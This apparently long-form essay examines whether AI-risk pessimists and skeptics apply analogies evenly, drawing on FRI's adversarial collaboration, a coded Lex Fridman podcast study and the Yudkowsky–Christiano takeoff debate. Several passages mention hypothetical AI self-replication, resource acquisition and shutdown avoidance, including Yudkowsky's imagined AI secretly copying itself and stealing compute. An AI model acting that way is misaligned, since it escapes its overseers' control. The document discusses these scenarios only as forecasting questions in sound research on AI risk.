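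The full discussions would be much better evidence. FRI knows each participant's forecasts, so a researcher wouldn't have to guess who was a pessimist. It also knows who was on each team, and therefore who had the chance to object to an analogy. Arguments on LessWrong lack that information. Karger estimated that the discussions contain roughly a million words about AI.

*What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used computational text analysis to study similar explanations from earlier forecasting tournaments. Among other things, the study looked for comparison classes (also called reference classes). The best forecasters used more of them than other people did, and also did more to weigh conflicting points of view.

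This shows that researchers can find and count comparisons in forecasters' writing. It doesn't show how evenly the forecasters tested them, because someone who lists five comparison classes that support their view uses more of them than someone who weighs one supporting class against one opposing class. To measure whether forecasters in the AI discussions scrutinized unwelcome comparisons more than welcome ones, the coders would also have to record which side each comparison supported, who challenged it and who left it unchallenged.

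## What the adversarial collaboration shows

After the 2022 tournament, FRI was unsure why so few participants had changed their minds. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 skeptics and 11 pessimists for an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree carry out together. After eight weeks of argument, the two camps' median forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 150. The participants also said what news would change their forecasts, so we can check whether each camp applies its rules to conclusions it would welcome.

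### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how FRI chose the two groups. In the tournament, the skeptics had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The pessimists were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and FRI expected their forecasts to be above 10%.

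The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Participants debated the question on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp, and FRI asked them to summarize each other's views.

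The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median pessimist spent 31. FRI also asked the skeptics to read essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on AI risk, and most skeptics attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Rosenberg and colleagues don't describe assigning similar skeptical reading to the pessimists. The skeptics therefore probably had more practice at considering arguments against their views.

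The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the pessimists' fell from 25% to 20%. Six pessimists lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change.

Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in these projects about whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated".

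At the end of FRI's project, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. The pessimists knew that skeptics think it would be hard to kill everyone and distrust arguments without real-life examples. The skeptics knew that pessimists consider alignment an unsolved problem and think competition will make AI companies careless. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the lists and concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, although some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

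This makes ignorance a poor explanation for uneven scrutiny, at least in this group. But people can state an argument accurately and still hold it to a higher standard than an argument they like.

### Slow change and displaced species

The camps started from different comparisons. Skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. Pessimists started from cases where a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared.

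Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary, so they can follow the same rule and still reach opposite conclusions. Skeptics find it extraordinary to claim that AI will kill off a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while pessimists find it extraordinary to claim that humans will keep surviving alongside something smarter.

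Most skeptics didn't reject the comparison with other species outright. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median pessimist said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450, though three of the 11 skeptics said never. The camps gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The median was 40% among pessimists and 30% among skeptics.

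So the skeptics mostly disagreed about how soon humans would be in the other species' position. Someone could accept both comparisons without contradiction, using the history of slow change to estimate when AI will become dominant and the history of other species to estimate what happens next. A researcher who recorded only that skeptics "reject the species analogy" would overstate how closely they scrutinized it.

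Two participants did the reverse of what the accusation of double standards predicts. One pessimist lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding a flaw in an analogy that supported their view, namely evidence that *Homo sapiens* had been less deadly to other human species than they had thought. One skeptic raised theirs from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly because they came up with an analogy that counted against their view. They were concerned about a period in which AIs would be gaining control without yet being clearly superior, and wrote that this might create a "Thucydides Trap", a reference to the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to end up at war.

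### Objections that might apply to both sides

Participants also rejected each other's comparisons, and we can check whether their reasons would also count against the comparisons they made themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues gave the participants aliases. Blake, a skeptic, objected to the idea that humans would want to "eradicate cockroaches" everywhere on Earth. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but no society has tried to drive them extinct, and most cockroaches live nowhere near people.

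This is a good objection to the claim that an AI would deliberately hunt down every human. It barely weakens the pessimists' main comparison, because humans could wipe out large mammals without intending to. Blake's own comparison was with Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. A pessimist could reply that programmers spent years repairing software before the deadline, so the quiet outcome doesn't show that the warnings were baseless. Blake mentioned Y2K only in brackets in a survey answer, so we can't tell whether Blake had considered this reply.

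Blake also said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has a solid grounding in something like mathematics. Applied evenly, that rule would also exclude theories about why AI will be harmless. Yet Blake argued that an AI would have easier options than violence, which has risks and drawbacks. This was also a theory, because nobody had observed a superhuman AI making that choice.

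Blake may therefore be applying a double standard, but they have a defense. If we can't predict from theory what a powerful AI will do, Blake could fall back on a low starting probability, and may have made the argument about violence only to answer pessimists on their own terms.

Other skeptics made bolder theoretical claims. Dean thought a superintelligent AI would very probably be neutral or good for humans because of how people would develop it and because of its inherent qualities. Blake distrusted theory, but Dean may have trusted it more, so the difference between them doesn't show that either was inconsistent.

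The same caution applies to pessimists. Wesley told Blake that sticking close to reference classes was less appropriate for AI than for most forecasts. Another pessimist, Pascal, thought base rates wouldn't help much if AI transformed the economy. Pessimists who dismiss economic history for this reason can still use the large mammals to illustrate how a more intelligent species gains control, but not to estimate the probability of extinction. Wesley also made a more even-handed point. Because different reference classes suggest different starting probabilities, people should doubt any that are extremely confident, 99% as much as 0.1%.

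Both camps also argued that long chains of specific events are unlikely. Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and pessimists said that many would have to go right for it to survive. If each chain has four steps, and each step has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A skeptic who reasons this way will put the chance of catastrophe at 6%, while a pessimist will put the chance of survival at 6% and the chance of catastrophe at 94%.

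Pessimists and skeptics can't both be right, so at least one side has treated a single route to an outcome as the only route or has misjudged the steps. A simple test for a double standard would be to ask each side to write out the steps to the opposite outcome. One pessimist, Yael, came close to doing this in the final survey by listing "Extinction looks conjunctive" (it needs several things all to happen) among the skeptics' best arguments and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" among the pessimists' best.

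### Measuring what would change a forecast

FRI asked participants about 37 possible events, nearly all of which would happen by 2030 or not at all. For each one, participants estimated how likely it was and what their forecast of existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. FRI then calculated the "value of information", which is how much a person should expect their forecast to change once they learn whether the event happened.

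The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which contains the project's anonymized data and code, gives the example of a participant called Eve. Eve put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks at 15%. Eve's catastrophe forecast would stay at 3% whether or not the attacks happened, so the value of learning whether they happened was zero.

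If *C* is the event and *U* is the catastrophe, the formula is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U)),

where D measures how far the new forecast *p* is from the old forecast *q*:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Rosenberg and colleagues use an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her forecast would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to about 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, D is about 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0027 in the second. The value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

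Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth about 0.217 to Alice. That is the maximum for her, and the question about AIs copying themselves is worth about 2.1% of it. The maximum is much smaller for someone who is already nearly certain. It is about 0.24 for someone who starts at 25%, but only 0.0034 for someone who starts at 0.1%, so it makes more sense to compare the camps by percentages of the maximum than by raw scores.

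The table gives results for five of the events. Before considering them, the median pessimist's forecast was 25% and the median skeptic's was 0.10%.

| News by 2030 | Pessimists' forecast if it happens | Skeptics' forecast if it happens | Share of maximum value, pessimists | Share of maximum value, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 0.10% | 2.43% | 0% |
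| The median superforecaster's risk estimate reaches 5% | 28% | 1% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.10% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Developers make a capable language model that never describes violence, and can explain why it won't | 8% | 0.10% | 0.49% | 0% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |

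All figures are medians. The pessimists' forecast in the last row stays at 25% even though the news has some value to them, because some would become more worried and others less.

### Whom each side trusts

Of the questions that will be settled by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people like themselves would move toward the other camp. The pessimists' question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The skeptics' question was whether the median estimate among the tournament's superforecasters would rise from 0.38% to at least 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that both groups trust authorities similar to themselves much more than the other side's authorities.

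The skeptics' 0% exaggerates how much they distrust alignment researchers. The median skeptic started with a forecast of only 0.10%, so reassuring news couldn't lower it by much. The median skeptic also saw a 3% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates. Even if a skeptic with these forecasts trusted the researchers enough to halve their own forecast too, the news would be worth only about 0.06% of the maximum. The gap between 2.43% and 0% therefore comes largely from the two camps' different starting forecasts.

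Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question wouldn't have changed their forecasts at all, which is a better sign of distrust. One of them, Gus, said the researchers seemed to think very differently, so it would depend on why they had changed their minds.

The two camps may still be following the same rule, which is to take notice when people whose reasoning they trust change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably treated a change of mind as a sign that something important had happened by 2030, rather than just deferring to their peers. Someone who thinks a group reasons badly today can expect its members to change their minds for bad reasons later.

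This rule is consistent, but it could make a camp very hard for outsiders to persuade. It would hide a double standard if skeptics distrusted alignment researchers for relying on theory but trusted a superforecaster whose reassurance also relied on theory. FRI's questions don't test for this, because they specify who changes their mind but not why.

At least one skeptic gave outsiders' views more weight than these hypothetical answers suggest. This participant's estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly because they had a better sense of the risk seen by Geoffrey Hinton and others who had helped develop AI.

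### Trust in theory

Pessimists were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while skeptics wanted real-world demonstrations. We can test whether each camp applies its standard consistently, or only when it supports its own view, by seeing how it responds to theoretical arguments for a reassuring conclusion.

Both camps thought there was a 5% chance that, by 2030, most people who had considered the matter carefully would agree on a theoretical solution to alignment. If that happened, the median pessimist's forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would stay at 0.10%. Pessimists would accept a theoretical argument against their usual conclusion, and skeptics would give little weight to one that supported theirs. This is what we would expect if both camps applied their rules evenly. If skeptics dismissed theory only when it was alarming, such an agreement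 should have lowered their forecast.

A panel chosen by the pessimists would decide whether the solution counted, so their answer could reflect trust in their own experts. The question about a language model that never describes violence had no such panel. It required the model to withstand attempts to trick it, and sound theoretical reasons to think it always would. The median pessimist would drop to 8%, and several said the theoretical part was what mattered to them. Trust in their own experts is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

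The evidence about skeptics is weaker because their forecasts were already too low to fall much. A skeptic whose forecast stays at 0.10% after hearing about a solution to alignment might distrust all theory, or might have expected somebody to solve the problem anyway.

But skeptics also said they would accept alarming evidence of the kind they asked for. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. If it or a similar group found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a controlled setting, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.10% to 1%. If nobody had found this by the end of 2030, the median pessimist's forecast would fall slightly, to 22.8%. For a typical pair of a skeptic and a pessimist, learning which of these had happened would be expected to remove about 5% of their disagreement.

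One skeptic, James, gave several reasons in advance why such a finding might not matter much. For example, an AI might only barely have the abilities, and the question didn't require it to harm anyone. These reasons are sensible, but they would also let a skeptic dismiss almost any result.

People may not respond to real news as they predict, though. Pessimists often said that particular AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts that spring because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. Their answers also depended on how long they thought about a question. FRI asked them twice about a pair of increasingly serious disasters caused by AI. Their median forecast of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent about 10 minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour, so the disasters went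 from raising their forecast to lowering it.

### Who the 22 participants were

With only 11 people in each camp, chance could have affected the results considerably. To see how much, FRI repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. Among skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above any given other question in about 75% of these samples. Among pessimists, the question about alignment researchers almost always ranked near the top. Many of the lower rankings were mostly noise, especially for skeptics.

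Resampling can't correct for how FRI recruited people. FRI looked for participants who would explain themselves well and cooperate with opponents, and it paid them for their time, so they were probably fairer to each other's analogies than people arguing on social media. Many of the skeptics were also more worried about AI than the label suggests. Gus said a 1% risk was high, so he is a poor proxy for people who think the whole subject is hype.

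The camps also differed by profession. Most of FRI's skeptics were superforecasters, and only two were domain experts. The pessimists were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or found through a wider search for AI researchers. Regardless of their views on AI, superforecasters might prefer base rates and trust other superforecasters. Separating the effects of camp and profession would require more superforecasters who fear AI and more AI experts who don't.

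## What coded transcripts and long debates show

FRI recruited 22 people to see how they would argue, while Koçak and colleagues used arguments that people had already made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Their study appears to be the closest thing yet to a systematic coding of the AI risk debate. It shows what kinds of claims the two sides disagree about, but not how often either side applies a double standard. Measuring that would require debates in which people answer each other's analogies, as Eliezer Yudkowsky did in a long argument with Paul Christiano in 2021.

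### From interviews to premises

The podcast study covers episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, except for two that the researchers couldn't obtain. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the summaries with the transcript and wrote a final version. The three models used the same process to extract each guest's conclusions and the chain of premises behind each one, and to mark whether the guest had stated each premise or left it unsaid. This produced the 1,943 conclusions, from 364 guest appearances.

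Two doctoral students checked the chains. They first extracted the arguments themselves from 30 of the summaries, then looked at what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In November 2025, one or both of them had reservations about 11 of 109 chains. They repeated the exercise with new output in June 2026, and this time both fully accepted 196 of 200 chains and found nothing that the models had made up. But because the students worked from summaries, they couldn't have noticed anything the summaries had left out. They also didn't check the later comparisons between guests.

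For 76% of the conclusions, the supporting argument had at least one unstated premise, which the models filled in on the assumption that the guest meant to be coherent. Yampolskiy, for example, never said that no complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely, but the models added this premise because his argument depends on it. This method is sensible for reconstructing arguments, but it could hide double standards. If a guest rejected one analogy and relied on a similar one, a model might add a premise that reconciles the two.

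### What the two sides disagree about

Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, the models classed 87 as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. The labels describe each conclusion, not the person who drew it. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, said that current AI is risky because it is unreliable and people misuse it, not because it is too capable. The models labeled this conclusion both optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about safety.

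The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different person. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The researchers then looked for the premises that clashed, and called a disagreement a root if it didn't depend on any other disagreement in the pair.

| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how common such premises are |
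|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgments | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what AI will do and why. People tend to need analogies for these questions because nobody has observed a superintelligent AI. But two groups that judged analogies fairly and held different beliefs about causes would produce the same table.

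Across the whole podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue more extensively. Longer arguments give critics more to object to, but this difference is too small to matter much. If listeners objected to a random 10% of premises, they would object to at least one premise in about 46% of arguments with 5.85 premises and 44% of those with 5.47.

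Within each topic, optimistic and pessimistic conclusions rested on much the same mix of premise types. This is compatible with FRI's finding that its pessimists were more willing than its skeptics to rely on theory, because the types describe the form of a claim, not the evidence for it. For example, the models classified as a fact LeCun's claim that "doomers" wrongly imagine superintelligence arriving in a single event.

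### Turbojets and perpetual motion

The study's main example of a disagreement about existential risk is the one between LeCun and Yampolskiy. Besides his spam filter analogy, LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, in a continuing game of cat and mouse. He also pointed out that engineers made turbojets safe over decades of refinement, without first discovering a general principle of safety. Yampolskiy added to his perpetual motion analogy that an existential catastrophe, unlike a cybersecurity failure, leaves no second chance.

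The models matched LeCun's history of countermeasures with Yampolskiy's point about second chances, and the turbojet with the perpetual motion machine. We can ask whether each man's objections also count against his own analogies. Someone who fails to build a perpetual motion machine can try again, so the machine differs from AI in the respect Yampolskiy emphasizes. But he uses the comparison to argue that permanent control is impossible, and the chance to try again doesn't affect that argument.

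LeCun also passes. He argued that the desire to dominate is hardwired into social species, and that developers have little reason to build it into AI. This objection applies to comparisons of AI with humans or chimpanzees, but not with turbojets or spam filters, which people also designed. A harder question is whether we can learn much from a turbojet about a machine that might resist its engineers. His answer isn't in the extracted argument.

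LeCun appeared in episode 416 and Yampolskiy in episode 431, and neither was replying to the other. The models paired their claims. The method pairs guests whether or not they have ever spoken to each other, so a conflict between their premises doesn't show that anyone challenged an analogy. Fridman was the only person always there to challenge the guests, and the researchers told the models to leave out his side of the conversation.

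The models also attributed the two men's disagreement about the analogies entirely to their disagreement about whether AI will advance gradually. If so, each man picked the analogy that fit the future he expected, which needn't involve a double standard. But that explanation seems doubtful, because Yampolskiy could agree that AI will advance gradually and still think nobody can control it forever.

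### Analogies without a category

The models had no category for analogies, so they labeled the comparison with perpetual motion as a definition, the one with the turbojet as a fact and the one with the spam filter as a causal claim. A researcher who wanted to count analogies would have to reread all the premises.

The appendix contains one disagreement that the models labeled "analogical", between guests named Howard and Reid. The researchers reclassified it as causal because their rule was to classify disagreements by subject, not form. That single label doesn't show that analogies are rare. The models found 21,524 disagreements across three topics, and they labeled the turbojet and perpetual motion disagreement causal from the start.

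The closest thing to a count of analogies is a catalog of the causal stories each side tells. One group contains four pessimistic arguments, from four speakers, in which AI rebels as in *Frankenstein* or *The Terminator*. Another contains four optimistic arguments, also from four speakers, including the claim that societies already manage similar risks from powerful agents with laws and safeguards. These counts show how often people told each kind of story, but not whether they would have accepted an equally good story with the opposite ending.

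Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good grounds for a belief. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, dismissed arguments for existential risk as unfalsifiable and said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. To find out whether he applies that rule evenly, we would need to check whether his own reassuring forecasts are falsifiable. The researchers instead compared his argument with one of Yudkowsky's, which suited their purpose of finding where two people disagree.

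A study of double standards could begin with 40 of the original pairs about existential risk, which were set aside. In each pair, the same person had reached both the optimistic and the pessimistic conclusion. Some of these people may have changed their minds between episodes, but a researcher could go back to the transcripts and check whether each person applied the same standards when arguing in both directions.

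### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden change

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by Christiano, another AI alignment researcher. The two then argued about it in an online chat. MIRI (2021), the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript that November.

Christiano expects powerful AI to transform the economy before anything more drastic happens. He predicts world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky expects growth to look ordinary until an AI abruptly kills everyone. Both take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, so this isn't a debate between a pessimist and a skeptic. Christiano's view is more reassuring only because gradual change would give people more warning.

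The table lists six comparisons from Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) as illustrations rather than data, because two people can't represent both camps and these comparisons are among the easier ones to test.

| Comparison | Who raised it | Objection | Do the objector's own comparisons survive the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans have nearly the same brains as chimpanzees but vastly more impact | Yudkowsky | Christiano: evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, while developers will try to make AI useful | Mostly, because he relies on technologies that people were trying to improve |
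| The first nuclear reactor crossed a sharp threshold | Yudkowsky | Christiano calls threshold models of AI "bonkers" | There is nothing to test, because he names no difference |
| DeepMind's AlphaGo leapt ahead of earlier Go programs | Yudkowsky | Christiano: a large lab had entered a field of individual programmers, and AI will attract far more investment | Yes, he applies the same reasoning to Nvidia |
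| Cultural evolution overtook biological evolution when it became as fast | Christiano | Yudkowsky: nobody can say when the two speeds were equal | Doubtful, because nobody has measured his figures for chimpanzees either |
| Competitive manufacturing improves smoothly | Christiano, according to Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky: the essay assumes this is the right comparison without defending it | Partly, because he defends the chimpanzee comparison at length but only lists some others |
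| An electrical device does nothing until somebody attaches its plug | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky withdraws it at once as a "facile bad analogy" | We can't tell, because he gives no reason |

In the argument about chimpanzees, Yudkowsky accepted that evolution works differently from AI development, but replied that a small change to a chimpanzee's brain had still produced something far more general, so such changes must be possible. Christiano's objection doesn't weaken that conclusion, but it does weaken the further inference that AI will probably advance in the same way, because developers trying to make AI useful may build very useful systems before they build anything like a human mind.

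Christiano applied the same testable rule to AlphaGo and to the chipmaker Nvidia, rather than inventing an excuse for one awkward precedent. He said that sudden jumps happen where people haven't spent much money, and that the AI industry will have spent trillions. When Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia could charge what Christiano thought was ten times its costs, Christiano gave much the same answer, saying that Nvidia had historically sold few chips, so its lead hadn't been worth much to competitors. He predicted that the lead would shrink as more money came in, and he admitted that he had lost a similar bet the year before, when Nvidia's shares rose 70% and the ones he had bought instead rose 50%.

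The best candidate for a double standard is Yudkowsky's response to the comparison with cultural evolution. He asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and how anyone could measure progress in AI at all. Yet he had argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the impact, and nobody has measured those quantities either. In his defense, the difference in impact is so large that the exact figure for it hardly matters, whereas Christiano needs a way to compare speeds to say when AI will overtake human researchers. The 95% is harder to defend, because the argument would be much weaker if the true figure were 50%.

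Another apparent inconsistency mostly disappears in context. When Christiano spoke of AI systems partway between today's and human-level ones, Yudkowsky warned him not to confuse imagination with knowledge. Yudkowsky had himself imagined an AI that secretly copies itself onto the internet and steals computing power, but he had explained that this was only one possible story, meant to show that Christiano's conclusion didn't follow from his premise. An imagined counterexample can show that without being evidence that events will unfold this way.

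Yudkowsky used Bitcoin to argue that inventions can succeed without a nearly-as-good predecessor, and later to argue that new products grow huge only when they escape regulation. When Christiano replied that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI industry of the time, he was answering only the second argument.

Yudkowsky also accused Christiano of something close to a double standard. He complained that the essay excluded every sudden change from the reference class while quietly keeping competitive manufacturing in. He then asked readers to imagine a reversed version that took sudden change as the default and criticized each argument for gradual change. He posed this only as a rhetorical question, but it is a good test. Somebody could write the second essay and see whether readers who found the first one fair also found the second one fair.

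The accusation that Christiano left a favorite analogy untested is less convincing if we read the chat as well as his essay. In the chat, he defended the comparison with competitive industries because he expected companies to be spending so much on AI that none could easily pull far ahead.

Both men also applied some of their own tests to themselves. Christiano insisted that nobody should claim credit for events they hadn't predicted. After explaining why AlphaGo fitted his view, he said he shouldn't get too much credit, because he was partly explaining it after the fact. Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to spell out how effort turns into results in evolution and in AI, and asked himself whether this demand for rigor was unfair. He thought it wasn't, because he had made that kind of argument in an earlier paper.

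### When the two sides write together

A joint statement can leave out objections that a chat would record, because it contains only what everyone was willing to sign. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 points of agreement between two groups with very different expectations. One group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. The other group, Kapoor and Narayanan, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which likens AI to gradual changes such as electricity and the internet.

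Three of the authors had attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 meant to find strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, none emerged. One of the three, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, drafted the statement after talking to the others, and they rewrote it together until everyone was satisfied.

The statement contains several analogies, but nobody challenges them. All the authors say that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI may eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution automated most physical ones, and that there will still be plenty for people to do. The *AI 2027* group responds that AI will soon become more important than any earlier technology, but doesn't say what is wrong with the comparison to the industrial revolution.

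In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* group calls its biggest disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, which would make Kapoor and Narayanan's claims about what AI can't do irrelevant. If a researcher counted objections in this document, both groups would have a scrutiny gap of zero, but that would reflect how the document was written more than how either group thinks.

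The joint statement better shows when each group considers a comparison fair. Kapoor and colleagues define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also agree that it won't be normal if that happens within the next decade, and Kapoor and Narayanan say their view will then have failed. The three *AI 2027* authors put their median dates for strong AGI at 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expect humans to remain better than any AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

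Electricity is therefore a fair comparison, by both groups' standards, for AI that falls short of strong AGI. An *AI 2027* author who rejected it in an argument about such systems would break a rule he had signed. So would Kapoor or Narayanan if they used the slow spread of electricity to argue that strong AGI arriving in 2030 would be harmless. Most people who argue about AI have never put such a rule in writing, so their inconsistencies are much harder to establish.

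## How coding and argument maps could measure the asymmetry

When people object to an analogy, they reveal rules for judging analogies that they may never have written down. A researcher can then check whether they apply the same objections to their own analogies. Doing this for a whole debate requires content coding, in which people use written rules to sort passages of text into categories and count them. Nobody appears to have coded the AI risk debate this way, but researchers have coded arguments in election debates, newspaper editorials and student essays, and their results suggest which parts would be hard.

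### Choosing the texts

The researchers should fix their set of texts before reading any of them. If they choose as they read, they will tend to include threads they remember, often because someone in them was inconsistent. They could take every forum thread about AI risk from a given year that has more than 20 comments, and publish the list before coding starts.

A debate between one pessimist and one skeptic is easy to follow but a poor test of double standards. The debaters raise most of their welcome analogies themselves, and few people attack their own arguments in public, so both would have a large scrutiny gap however fair they were. In a discussion with several people from each camp, a pessimist can at least challenge another pessimist's analogy.

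The two camps also tend to write in different places. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, say that academics have written extensively about the danger, while criticism of the argument that AI poses an existential risk appears mostly in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces. They mention an exception by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, but find "hardly any scholarly publications" that develop the skeptical position systematically.

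If so, a sample of academic papers would contain few skeptics. Taking pessimists from journals and skeptics from newspapers would be worse, because it would compare two kinds of writing as well as two camps. A journal author has to satisfy reviewers and has thousands of words to discuss an analogy's weaknesses, whereas a person quoted in a newspaper may get two sentences. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the camps only within the same venue, but they will then miss skeptics who think the subject isn't worth discussing with pessimists.

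Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three popular skeptical arguments but deliberately don't attribute the full arguments to particular people, so the study couldn't use them to check anyone's consistency. One of the three, the Distraction Argument, also doesn't depend on an analogy. It holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. If many skeptics argue this way, a study of analogies will cover less of their case than of the pessimists'.

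### Finding every analogy

Coders may have to read a lot of text to find enough analogies. *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) found only 12 arguments from analogy among the 505 inferences in the first 2016 presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. One was Clinton's argument that anyone too dangerous to fly is too dangerous to buy a gun. *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025) found that only 31 of the 4,837 relations between statements in 226 Chinese student essays were metaphorical.

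The AI debate probably contains more analogies than these texts, but a study would need hundreds. If a camp challenged about 40% of 200 alarming analogies and about 40% of 200 reassuring ones, the margin of error on its scrutiny gap would be roughly 10 points either way. If analogies were as rare as in the Clinton–Trump debate, finding 400 would require checking almost 17,000 inferences.

Analogies may seem rare partly because of how researchers set up their categories. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado had a panel of language models sort more than a thousand arguments by whether they worked through inference, analogy, contradiction or division into cases. Mathematical proofs used all four methods, while legal and everyday arguments relied almost entirely on inference. The legal result is surprising because lawyers constantly argue from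 earlier cases, but a coder could label many of those arguments as either inference or analogy. The models that Koçak and colleagues used had no category for analogies and put them in other categories. Long lists of categories have gaps too. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) reports that the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton found that 37.1% of the political arguments he examined fitted none of the 14 types he had chosen. A study of double standards could avoid this problem by coding only whether each passage is an analogy.

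Coders could decide what counts as an argument from analogy by using the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They would include "AI will escape its makers' control, as an engineered virus can" but leave out a passing mention of an "AI arms race" that supports no conclusion. They would need a separate category for implied analogies, such as Barnett's picture of AIs "born directly into our society".

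Even with a rule, people find different arguments in the same text. Lindahl, Borin and Rouces Gonzalez (2019), in *Towards Assessing Argumentation Annotation*, asked two linguistics students to mark all the arguments in 30 Swedish newspaper editorials. One marked 345 and the other 195, partly because the first often counted each reason for a conclusion as a separate argument. They agreed on only 71 conclusions, an overlap score of 0.26, where 1 would mean they had marked all the same ones. One student found two analogies and the other found one. The students had very little instruction, so better training might have helped.

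At least two coders should therefore search each text for analogies, and the researchers should consider everything that any coder finds. The coders should search with the replies removed, because an angry reply draws attention to the analogy it answers. Coders who can see the replies will overlook more of the analogies that nobody challenged, so the challenge rates will be too high, possibly by different amounts for the two kinds of analogy.

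### Recording the objections

For each analogy, the coders would record the source, the conclusion about AI and whether that conclusion is alarming or reassuring. They could use the form Walton (2014) gives in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*: a conclusion is plausible in the source case and the target case is similar, so a comparable conclusion is plausible in the target case. The coders would have to classify each analogy as alarming or reassuring by its conclusion, because either side can use the same source, such as a corporation.

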